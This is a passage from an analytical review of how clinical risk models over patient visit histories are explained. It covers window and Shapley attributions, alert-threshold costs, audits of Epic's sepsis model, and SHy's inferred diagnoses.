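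AlSaad and colleagues search for the group of visits with the highest score by sliding windows of different widths along the patient's history. The search is fast because a patient with 14 visits has 105 runs of consecutive visits, compared with 16,383 possible groups. But it can't isolate visits that are far apart. If only visits 2 and 9 matter, the smallest window that contains both also includes the six visits between them. The search may also favour wide windows if most visits raise the score a little.

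They tested the method on 11,071 US children who had respiratory symptoms before the age of five, 6,159 of whom had an asthma diagnosis after the age of six. The networks forecast which children would have that diagnosis. A network that read the visits forwards reached an AUC of 0.831, one that read them in both directions reached 0.819, and logistic regression reached 0.702. The children averaged more than nine visits each, so there was more history to explain than in MIMIC-III.

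One child had 14 visits, none of which stood out on its own. In the search, visits 1 to 4 together had the highest score. They recorded congenital anomalies and asthma in the first year of life, followed by a sleep disorder and breathing symptoms. A doctor could recognise this pattern of early illness, which the separate scores did not show.

To check the scores, AlSaad and colleagues planted an artificial visit with a made-up diagnosis code in the children's records. The planted visit always received the highest score when every child with later asthma had it and no other child did, and never when it was equally common in both groups. The method can therefore find a strong, known signal. But that signal was a single visit, which a method that scores one visit at a time should also find. To test the claim about groups of visits, they would have had to plant two visits that raised the risk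 only when both were present.

A comparison with logistic regression has the same weakness. For 5,000 children with asthma, the highest-scoring visit was also the regression's most important visit in 60% of cases and among its top three in 90%. The regression ignores the order of visits and adds up the importance of individual diagnoses, so agreement with it is not evidence about combinations.

The groups can also be unsurprising. Among children whose asthma the networks correctly forecast, the most common top-scoring pair was two visits that each recorded asthma. This pairing doesn't show whether the second visit added anything to the first. AlSaad and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one group of patients and that diagnosis codes identify childhood asthma with only moderate accuracy. They did not test whether the groups helped clinicians.

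### Scoring windows of time

Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, deal with repetition more directly. Their method, WinIT, removes a feature from a given time until the forecast, then compares the effect with that of starting the removal one step later:

importance at time a = i(a to b) − i(a + 1 to b)

Here b is the time of the forecast, and i is the change in the forecast when the feature is unknown over that period. A separate network uses the patient's earlier data to fill in plausible values for that period. WinIT then averages the importance over several later forecasts to capture delayed effects.

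For the repeated kidney diagnosis, removing all three entries lowers the risk by 25 points, while removing the last two changes nothing. Visit 1 therefore scores 25 and the others zero, assuming that the values filled in never include the diagnosis. The table compares the methods on a single forecast, in percentage points:

| | Pair: visit 2 | Pair: visit 3 | Repeat: visit 1 | Repeat: visit 2 | Repeat: visit 3 |
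|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one visit | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 20 | 20 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| WinIT | 40 | 40 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

WinIT correctly attributes the full rise to the kidney disease and traces it to the first diagnosis. It doesn't show that any one of the three entries would have been enough, and it reveals the pair no better than simple removal does.

Leung and colleagues tested WinIT on a model that predicts death from 48 hours of vital signs and laboratory results in MIMIC-III. When they masked the 5% of observations that WinIT scored highest, the model's AUC fell by 0.098. It fell by 0.068 when they masked the observations chosen by the next-best method, and by 0.021 when they masked those chosen by integrated gradients. These figures come from a masking rule that also hides all later values of a masked measurement, which favours methods that pick early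 observations. WinIT still ranked first under two other rules, but some of the other methods changed order.

The measurements in that test were hourly, but visits are irregular, so a window of ten visits could cover a month of treatment or ten years of check-ups. Leung and colleagues also see scoring each observation separately as a limitation. They want future methods to identify trends across several observations, which they expect to be easier to interpret.

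A later method, *WinTSR* (2024), reduces the computation by masking one feature at one time step and multiplying the effect by the effect of masking the whole step. In the example with three kidney diagnoses, both effects are zero, so WinTSR would also miss the kidney disease.

Work on visit records still faces the same problem. *Graph-Enhanced Disease Trajectory Discovery and Temporal Endpoint Forecasting* (2026) argues that attention weights and similar quantities can indicate which visits influenced a forecast but don't necessarily show a direction of progression from the patient's history to possible outcomes. It adds an explicit structure of disease progression to a model of the visit sequence. SHy's patterns can also connect diagnoses from different visits.

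### Order, gaps and change

An explanation that scores each visit separately can't show the order of two visits or the gap between them, which depend on both visits. Suppose the invented patient's risk is 45% only if the breathlessness came within a year of the kidney diagnosis. The Shapley values for the two visits would still be 20 each, so the doctor would not learn that the timing mattered.

The time between visits can carry medical information. For example, *SynEHR* (2026), which describes a method for generating artificial patient records, notes that a patient in routine follow-up returns at steady intervals. Even so, AlSaad and colleagues gave their networks the order of the visits but not the dates. SHy also uses the order without the dates, and the version of Doctor AI that Panigutti and colleagues explained does not use the time between visits.

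One participant in their experiment asked to see these gaps, and adding dates to the display would be easy. But a doctor who saw the dates beside the forecast might assume the model had used them, so the display would need a note that the dates are only for reference.

AICare, the system for kidney and obstetric patients, does give its network the time between visits. Developers of such a model could show the effect of a gap by changing only the dates and running the model again. Choi and colleagues similarly reversed the order of a patient's visits in RETAIN. The altered record has to remain medically plausible, though, or the result will mostly show how the model handles unusual data.

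A trend is also a relation between visits. Lung function that falls from 80% to 75% to 70% of the expected value means something different from the same three results in reverse. Luo, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Using Computational Methods to Improve Integrated Disease Management*, plan to give models such trends as inputs, including the slope of a patient's lung function over the past year and whether the patient has been collecting steroid tablets more often. An explanation could then give the decline as a reason instead of scoring the three results separately.

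Luo and colleagues argue that the usual explanation methods can't properly handle data recorded over time. Their paper is a plan for a six-year study, so it doesn't show whether trends make explanations more useful. Diagnosis codes also capture trends only roughly, such as when a patient's kidney disease moves to a more advanced stage.

### The cost of showing everything

The main argument against full-history explanations is that doctors have little time to read them. The number of possible combinations of visits grows quickly as the history gets longer. Ten visits form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and a hundred form 4,950 pairs. Most of the clinicians in the study by Brown and colleagues wanted to see only a few important features.

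The first Doctor XAI display showed the full history, and its example patient had nine diagnoses at one visit and ten at the next. Of the participants, 85% reported no difficulty using the forecast alone, and 68% reported none with the explanation added. One participant wrote that the explanation "made the decision making much slower than usual". Another wanted it to list only the codes relevant to heart disease.

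AlSaad and colleagues use the example of a child with 19 visits to argue for highlighting only a few. The last five visits had the highest scores, and the authors suggest that a doctor could concentrate on those instead of reading the full record. This saves time, but it is safe only if the scores are accurate for the 14 visits the doctor skips. In the example of the repeated diagnosis, scores based on removing one visit at a time would lead the doctor to skip all three visits that matter.

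A shorter history may still contain most of the information needed for a forecast. Meng and colleagues found that medication forecasts improved as their model received more of a patient's earlier visits. But cutting ReLMem's memory to an eighth of its size lowered its F1 score by only about three points. For next-visit diagnosis, ReLMem scored 35.4%, compared with 36.3% for the same model with the full history. ReLMem's memory consists of numbers that no doctor can read, so these results don't show that a short written summary would work as well.

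Panigutti and colleagues redesigned their display to limit how much doctors have to read while keeping the full history available. The home screen highlights patients at high risk, and a doctor who wants to know the reasons sees the plain sentence first. One click then places the relevant diagnoses on a timeline, and another adds the rest of the patient's history.

Ten members of the research team judged the new display more usable than the old one. They had no medical background, so this checked the design without testing it with its intended users.

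Busy doctors may read only the sentence, so it has to contain the most important information. Doctor XAI's rules have an advantage over separate scores here, because they join conditions with "and". With an alert threshold of 30%, both models in the first table could give the rule "kidney disease and breathlessness, therefore heart failure". The doctor would learn from it that the risk would fall below the threshold if either diagnosis were missing, but not whether it would fall to 25% or 5%.

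### Summarising a period

Another way to shorten a history is to count events over a fixed period. *A Roadmap for Automating Lineage Tracing* (Luo, 2021) gives the example of a patient with asthma who had two asthma-related emergency visits in the past 12 months and an average breathing rate between 25 and 28 breaths per minute. The patient will therefore probably need emergency or hospital care for asthma in the next 12 months.

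This rule takes seconds to read and shows repetition, which separate scores handle badly. But the count would be the same whether both visits happened last week or eight months apart, and a visit from 13 months ago would not count.

The count can also hide what the visits were for. In Luo's example, which he modelled on real records, the two emergency visits were in February and October 2020. The main diagnosis was fainting at one and a viral infection at the other. Both count as asthma-related because asthma was among the other diagnoses. A doctor who knew this might take the rule less seriously.

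Luo therefore proposes letting doctors click on the count to see the visits behind it, with the date, main diagnosis, department, doctor and hospital for each. Finding these visits by hand can be slow, because a patient with asthma may have more than 100 contacts with the health system in a year. The proposal is a plan for future research and has not been tested.

Even with a complete list of the visits, the rule would not be faithful to the model, because Luo's method finds its rules separately, by looking for patterns that often precede poor outcomes in the training data. When the model places a patient at high risk, the method shows the rules that fit that patient, whatever the model based its forecast on.

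### What hospital tools show

The tools hospitals use show anything from a single number to a risk curve with supporting detail. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* cites a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic records, as a prominent example of a tool that alerts clinicians with a single risk score. CONCERN shows the main factors and how the risk has changed, but only for the current hospital stay.

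AICare, which the participating hospitals have built into their daily work, comes closer to a full-history explanation. It charts the patient's risk across visits, and the clinician can add the trend of a chosen test result to the chart. A separate list scores the features behind the latest forecast. The clinician can see, for example, that the risk rose as a blood protein fell, but not whether the forecast depended on the combination of two particular visits.

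In the study of AICare, 16 clinicians and trainees each assessed ten real cases, five with the system and five with a plain summary of the record. They reported a lower mental workload and more confidence with AICare, and took about the same time per case. The researchers compared accuracy only for the eight participants at one hospital, where it was 72.5% with AICare and 62.5% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The plain summary included neither the forecast nor the explanations, so the study can't separate their effects.

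Participants rated the risk curve the most useful part of AICare, at 83 out of 100. But several found the chart "messy" or overwhelming when it showed multiple measurements at once, and a senior nurse suggested making the main curve more prominent. Experienced clinicians examined individual points on the curve more often than junior clinicians. This fits the idea behind the staged display, since clinicians differ in how much of the history they want to explore.

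AICare also uses only part of a patient's medical history. Its models use records from a single department, covering long-term dialysis or one pregnancy, with an average of 6 to 19 visits per patient. That may be enough for the risks it predicts, but a forecast of heart failure could depend on diagnoses from several departments over many years.

Newer products search the record more broadly. *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to use an Epic tool that draws insights from patients' records for outpatient visits. Finding useful information in a record is a different task from showing how a model used it to make a forecast. Other hospitals may have tools that explain forecasts this way, but neither AICare nor CONCERN provides a full-history explanation that researchers have tested with clinicians.

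Missing records from other providers limit all such displays. If the invented patient has no recorded visits for two years, they may have been well or gone to another hospital. A model that receives only one hospital's records gets the same gap in both cases, so a doctor can't tell which happened from an explanation that highlights the gap.

Pooling records from different facilities fills only some of the gaps in a patient's history. The database behind the asthma study covered 561 US health care facilities, but a child who received asthma care only at a clinic outside the database could still have counted as not having asthma.

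## Missed diagnoses and missing entries in the record

When an important diagnosis is missing from the record, like the asthma of a child treated outside the database, a model can underestimate the patient's risk and miss a case, meaning that it doesn't flag a patient who later develops the disease. Missed cases and missing entries cause different problems for explanations. A doctor usually gets no explanation for a missed case, since there is no alert to explain. An explanation meant to compensate for missing entries may cite a diagnosis that nobody made.

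### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Missing a case of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, clearly does more harm than a false alarm. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. A false alarm may lead to a needless blood test and take some of a nurse's time. In forecasts of heart failure, a miss is usually still worse than a false alarm, but by less. A needless heart ultrasound takes up an appointment and causes some worry, while a patient whose heart failure nobody expects may first get treatment in an emergency department.

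These two costs determine the best alert threshold. Let p be the patient's risk, C_M the cost of a miss and C_F the cost of a false alarm. If the system stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_M. If it flags the patient, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. Flagging is better when the first is larger than the second, which gives:

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss is 19 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%.

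The formula also shows how much worse a threshold treats a miss than a false alarm. A threshold of 20% implies that a miss is four times as bad, and one of 50% implies that the two are equally bad. Dao, Phan and colleagues (2025) present *CURENet*, a model that predicts ten common conditions from doctors' notes, laboratory results and the timing of visits. They argue that finding more of the true cases reduces the risk of missing critical diagnoses. But they turn each of the ten probabilities into a yes or no at 50%, which is right only if a missed diagnosis is no worse than a false alarm. In a separate test on heart failure in MIMIC-III, 83% of CURENet's positive forecasts were correct, but it missed 34% of the cases.

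C_M should include only harm that an alert could have prevented. If earlier treatment makes no difference, C_M is close to zero, however serious the disease. Catching a case can even do harm through overdiagnosis, which means diagnosing a disease that would never have troubled the patient. For example, finding a very slow-growing prostate cancer can lead to unnecessary surgery with lasting side effects.

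Suppose that missing a dangerous cancer is as bad as 19 false alarms, that treating a harmless one is as bad as 5 false alarms, and that half of the cancers are harmless. Catching a cancer is then worth 0.5 × 19 − 0.5 × 5 = 7 false alarms on average, and the threshold rises from 5% to 1 / (1 + 7), or 12.5%. The usual accuracy measures count every flagged patient who later has a recorded cancer as a success, whether or not the cancer was dangerous.

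Forecasting a rare disease can lead to many needless tests. When Gao and colleagues flagged the 5% of RAVEN's forecasts with the highest two-year risk of pancreatic cancer, they caught 18% of the cases, with about 550 flags for each one caught. If every flag led to a scan, some healthy patients would need further tests for harmless abnormalities.

### Most heart failure cases get no alert

RAVEN's results for heart failure show how many cases a reasonable threshold can miss. Gao and colleagues tested it on 263,220 prediction windows, each a forecast for one patient on one date, made from the previous 365 days of records. Heart failure followed within two years in 2,874 windows (1.09%) and within five years in 4.16%. The two-year cases are all from the second year because the team excluded anyone diagnosed in the first year after the forecast.

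Flagging the top 5% of windows caught 37% of these cases. At that rate, in 100,000 windows with 1,100 cases, the system would flag about 407 cases and miss 693. The table applies the reported rates to 100,000 windows at several thresholds. The last column totals the errors, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 19.

| Windows flagged | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | Total cost |
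|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,100 | 0 | 20,900 |
| 1,000 | 135 | 965 | 865 | 19,200 |
| 5,000 | 407 | 693 | 4,593 | 17,760 |
| 8,270 | 550 | 550 | 7,720 | 18,170 |

If a miss is counted as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging 5,000 windows is the best of these options. Flagging 8,270 would catch another 143 cases but add about 22 false alarms for each of them, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 22 times as bad as a false alarm. So even with misses weighted this heavily, a hospital using this model could do little better than leave well over half of the cases without an alert. To catch more cases without more false alarms, it would need either more information about patients or a model that ranks them better.

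The calculation assumes that doctors respond to every alert. Suppose that with 8,270 alerts they grew tired and acted on only 70%. They would catch 385 cases, fewer than if they had received 5,000 alerts and acted on all of them. With alert fatigue, each additional false alarm does more harm because it also makes doctors more likely to ignore correct alerts.

The 693 misses are counted by window, and the 81,259 patients had about three windows each, so a patient whom the system misses on one date may get an alert later. A later alert helps only if it comes in time, so Gao and colleagues also measure the share of patients with a disease whom RAVEN flagged no later than the first recorded diagnosis. For heart attacks, this share nearly doubled when they sharply reduced the training reward for repeated codes, though RAVEN's overall precision and recall tended to fall.

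A hospital also couldn't apply a 5% threshold to RAVEN's original scores, because they are not reliable as probabilities. For two-year heart failure, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 1.06 percentage points, almost as large as the base rate. Gao and colleagues reduced the gap to 0.07 points with Platt scaling, which converts scores into probabilities using a curve, here fitted on a separate group of patients. Platt scaling doesn't change the ranking of patients, so it doesn't affect the figures in the table.

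The forecasts for different periods can also contradict each other. A patient's five-year risk can't be lower than their four-year risk, but RAVEN's heart failure scores rose or stayed level at every step from one to five years in only 47% of windows. A patient could get an alert for one period and none for a longer one.

### Explaining a low score

If a hospital shows explanations only with alerts, doctors will see them for 5,000 of the 100,000 windows. The 693 missed cases are among the other 95,000, so even a perfectly faithful explanation method won't help those patients.

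Explaining every low score would not solve the problem. On average, a doctor would have to read 137 explanations to come across one missed case, and that explanation might look much like the other 136. The hospital could limit the extra explanations to patients just below the threshold, but for a doctor who has to read them, they are in effect more alerts and take just as much time.

Explanations of low scores are more promising when the doctor already has a reason to look. Suppose the invented patient tells the doctor about the breathlessness at visit 3, and the doctor writes it in the notes but nobody enters the code. In the earlier Shapley example, leaving out that code lowers the predicted risk of heart failure from 27% to 16%. With an alert threshold of 20%, the doctor no longer gets an alert. If the doctor suspects heart failure anyway and opens the explanation, an attribution correctly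 shows that the kidney disease added 6 points, but it leaves out the breathlessness because it scores only recorded codes.

A list of absent findings would be more useful here. The system could add findings to the record one at a time, rerun the model and report, for example, "Breathlessness is not recorded. With it, the risk would be 27%." A doctor who has just heard the patient describe breathlessness would see why the score was low. Doctor XAI offers an early version of this idea by displaying absent conditions that would have changed a forecast.

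Choosing which findings to list is difficult because a vocabulary like SHy's has 4,880 codes. The findings that raise the forecast most may be the least helpful. For example, adding a drug that doctors prescribe mainly for heart failure would probably raise the predicted risk sharply, but only because patients who take it tend to have the diagnosis already. A useful list would include only findings that are common in similar patients and that a doctor can check with a question or a simple examination. The doctor would also have to judge whether a finding is missing from the record because the patient doesn't have it or because nobody asked.

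Showing which history the model lacked is simpler. Some of the clinicians in Toronto asked for this, and a program can produce much of it without an attribution method. In Gao and colleagues' tests, for instance, RAVEN's forecasts used only the past year. If the invented patient's kidney diagnosis were two years old and nobody had coded it since, it could not have raised the forecast risk. A line reading "based on records from the past 12 months" would warn the doctor.

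The gaps can be much larger when a model moves to another hospital. Gao and colleagues also tested RAVEN on records from Stanford, which used different codes. They could translate 92% of the medication entries but only 29% of the diagnosis entries. They also left out vital signs and other unsupported data, so RAVEN received about a quarter of the dataset's rows. A doctor who knew this would have good reason not to be reassured by a low score. However, a display can list only the gaps the hospital knows about.

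A low score is sometimes due mainly to something the doctor can't act on. Part of RAVEN's accuracy comes from ranking older people above younger ones, and its AUC for two-year heart failure falls from 0.857 to 0.810 when the test includes only people aged 45 and over. Among people under 40, heart failure followed in 147 of about 91,000 windows. If a 38-year-old is about to develop heart failure, the main explanation for their low score might be that they are young.

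The experiments in earlier sections don't show whether any of these displays would help clinicians catch missed cases. Brown and colleagues used only high-risk patients, and Panigutti and colleagues used only correct forecasts of a heart attack. In two cases, McInerney and colleagues' system led clinicians to raise their estimate of a risk that a later note confirmed, but the clinicians saw the evidence for every patient, with no alert threshold.

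A better test would give doctors the records of patients who scored below the threshold, a few of whom later developed the disease. Some doctors would see the score alone, others an attribution, and others a list of absent findings and missing history. Researchers would then count the cases each group caught and the healthy patients it sent for tests. The test would also need to include doctors who suspected the disease before seeing the score. A convincing explanation of a low score could lead them to drop a correct suspicion, which is the same over-reliance that wrong alerts can cause.

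### What audits of the Epic sepsis model found

A hospital has to follow up the patients who got no alert to find out how many cases a tool misses in practice. Researchers at Michigan Medicine did this for the first version of Epic's sepsis model in 2021, using 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model missed 1,709 (67%), even though it gave alerts for 18% of all stays. Of the 843 cases it caught, only 183 involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

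The audit found an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The University of Michigan's news release on the audit, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, gives one likely reason. Epic had in effect trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and clinicians miss some cases. If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis, the diagnosis was missing from the training data, and the model learned from that patient as an example of someone without sepsis. This can lead the model to miss cases later.

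The first version was a penalised logistic regression, one of the easiest types of model to explain, but it still missed many cases.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that earlier evaluations of the model at other hospitals found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, different sepsis alert systems in emergency departments caught between 10% and 100% of cases, and between 5.8% and 54% of their alerts were correct.

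In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems. It did better than the first version at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients.

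To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of cases. This choice fixed the share of missed cases at 40%, and a lower threshold would have caught more. Some patients also had no usable score. On Epic's advice, the team ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. The last column of the table also counts these patients as missed.

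| Health system | Threshold score | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded | Share of all sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 13% | 30.1% | 42% |
| Oregon | 29 | 26% | 15.4% | 51% |
| Emory | 37 | 25% | 9.8% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 20.0% | 48% |

A hospital can't copy another hospital's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own threshold of 14, it would have missed more than 40% of the cases that had a score.

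When the model caught a case, the alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. That is enough time to matter if delays are as harmful as the mortality figures suggest. But Wong and colleagues measured the timing of alerts, not whether the alerts helped patients.

The old version's problems persisted after the new one was released because many organisations kept using it. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. When a later analysis of several studies criticised Epic's tools, a company spokesperson told the journalist Vaidya that most of the studies had tested first-generation models. This is a fair point about the newer model, but the criticism still matters for patients in hospitals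 that use the older one.

These audits counted alerts and cases, so they don't show whether explanations would have helped clinicians find the patients the model missed. They did identify a group of patients with sepsis who got no alert, which a study of that question would need.

### Diagnoses that SHy adds to the record

SHy, the model that forecasts from small patterns of diagnoses, adds diagnoses to past visits where they seem to be missing, then extracts its patterns from the expanded record. Yu and colleagues argue that an explanation limited to recorded diagnoses can leave out conditions that matter for the forecast.

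It chooses them by comparing each diagnosis with each visit:

S_ij = average over k of cos(Φ_k ∘ M_i, Φ_k ∘ V_j)

M_i is the embedding of diagnosis *i*, and V_j is the average embedding of the diagnoses at visit *j*. Each Φ_k is a list of trained weights that emphasises different positions in the embeddings. The cosine is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose hypertension has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and the invented patient's second visit has (0.6, 0.8). With a single list of equal weights, the similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. SHy would probably add hypertension to that visit, which seems right because staff coded it at the visits before and after.

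SHy adds a number of diagnoses equal to a fixed fraction of those already recorded. If the fraction were one third, SHy would add two entries to the invented patient's six, whether the record lacked ten diagnoses or none. A patient with a long, careful record would get more additions than one with a short, patchy record, although the second patient probably needs them more.

Similarity between codes also doesn't show that the patient had the disease. SHy builds each code's embedding partly from its broader ICD categories, so the embeddings for acute and chronic respiratory failure start out similar. SHy could add one diagnosis because staff had recorded the other, even if they had deliberately chosen between the two.

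### How well SHy copes with hidden diagnoses

To test SHy on incomplete records, Yu and colleagues hid 25% or 75% of the past diagnoses of the patients in the test set, chosen at random. They compared the resulting forecasts with those of three strong competitors. The table shows Recall@20:

| | SHy | T-LSTM | AdaCare | CGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, nothing hidden | 38.3% | 37.4% | 36.7% | 36.8% |
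| MIMIC-III, 25% hidden | 36.0% | 35.0% | 34.4% | 34.5% |
| MIMIC-III, 75% hidden | 30.2% | 27.2% | 28.9% | 26.5% |
| MIMIC-IV, nothing hidden | 42.7% | 42.7% | 42.6% | 42.0% |
| MIMIC-IV, 25% hidden | 39.5% | 39.2% | 38.2% | 37.7% |
| MIMIC-IV, 75% hidden | 32.1% | 31.7% | 17.5% | 21.7% |

SHy was the most accurate model in all four tests with hidden diagnoses, but on MIMIC-III it led the next-best model by only about one percentage point. Most of that lead existed before any diagnoses were hidden. With 75% of diagnoses hidden, SHy lost 21.17% of its original recall and AdaCare lost 21.25%, so the two were almost equally robust.

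The results on MIMIC-IV are more favourable to SHy. With 75% hidden, AdaCare and CGL lost about half their recall or more, while SHy lost a quarter. T-LSTM's recall held up nearly as well as SHy's, but on a measure that gives more credit for correct diagnoses near the top of the list, T-LSTM lost 45% of its score and SHy lost 22%.

SHy's patterns contained few of the hidden diagnoses. On MIMIC-III, they recovered 4.83% when a quarter were hidden and 0.74% when three quarters were hidden, compared with 10.14% and 1.67% on MIMIC-IV. The average MIMIC-III patient had about 18 past diagnoses, so the higher rate of 4.83% amounts to roughly one recovered diagnosis for every five patients.

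Yu and colleagues attribute the low recovery rate to the training term that keeps explanations short, which drops added diagnoses that aren't important for the forecast. That is plausible, but it's still unclear how much the additions help, because every version of SHy they compare includes the step that adds diagnoses. The message passing or some other part of the design might explain why SHy copes well with missing data.

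The SHy paper also takes the low recovery rate as a sign that SHy rarely adds diagnoses the patient didn't have. But the recovery rate measures how many of the hidden diagnoses SHy found. It doesn't measure how many of SHy's additions were correct, which would matter more to a doctor reading the explanation. If SHy added ten diagnoses and one of them was a hidden one, the other nine could be wrong without changing the rate.

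Hiding diagnoses at random also doesn't fully match how records become incomplete. Staff are more likely to leave out a long-standing condition when a patient comes in with something urgent. The researchers could hide only diagnoses that someone had made, so the test doesn't cover diseases that no doctor had found.

### Whether to accept a diagnosis nobody recorded

In the case study of the 53-year-old woman, SHy added pneumonia to her first visit. Yu and colleagues justify the addition by noting that she had bronchiectasis, a lung disease with widened airways, at the same visit and pneumonia at later ones. The pattern with the largest weight includes pneumonia at all three visits, so the main reason for the forecast apparently relies in part on a first-visit diagnosis that staff had not recorded.

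There is a good argument for showing the added diagnosis. Doctors know that records are incomplete and fill in gaps themselves, so few would object to an explanation that assumed the invented patient still had hypertension at visit 2. If the model used the added diagnosis, leaving it out would also make the explanation less faithful. And an unexpected diagnosis might prompt the doctor to ask about an illness that was never recorded.

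On the other hand, a doctor can't look up a diagnosis that isn't in the chart. The reasoning can also become circular. SHy inferred the earlier pneumonia partly from the woman's other lung problems and later pneumonia, and the resulting pattern of repeated pneumonia supported a forecast of more. The added entry contains no new information about her, but it makes the pattern look more consistent. Unlike hypertension, pneumonia usually clears up, so having it later is only weak evidence of having had it before.

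Dao and colleagues report a more encouraging case, in which CURENet listed hypertension at a patient's first visit but staff didn't record it until the second. They suggest that such false alarms may be real conditions that nobody had documented yet. But hypertension is among the most common diagnoses in the data, so a model that listed it for nearly everyone would often seem to have found it early. To rule this out, they would have to check whether patients with these false alarms later have the diagnosis recorded more often than similar patients whom CURENet didn't flag.

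CURENet may also have had direct evidence of high blood pressure. There was no earlier visit to forecast from, so it must have used information from the first visit, and its input includes the medical history and medication sections of the notes. If those sections mentioned high blood pressure, the diagnosis was missing only from the codes. A doctor could check this in seconds if the explanation quoted the sentence that mentioned it.

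Adding a diagnosis to a patient's record can make the risk look higher than it is. If the model adds breathlessness to the invented patient's record, the forecast rises from 16% to 27% and crosses the 20% threshold. But the model was trained on incomplete records, so its 16% is already an average over patients without the code, including some who were breathless but whose doctors didn't record it. The higher figure is justified only if something else suggests that this patient was breathless.

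An explanation should therefore mark added diagnoses as guesses and show the forecast with and without them. If the forecast crosses the alert threshold only because of a guessed diagnosis, the system could prompt the doctor to check it before raising an alert.
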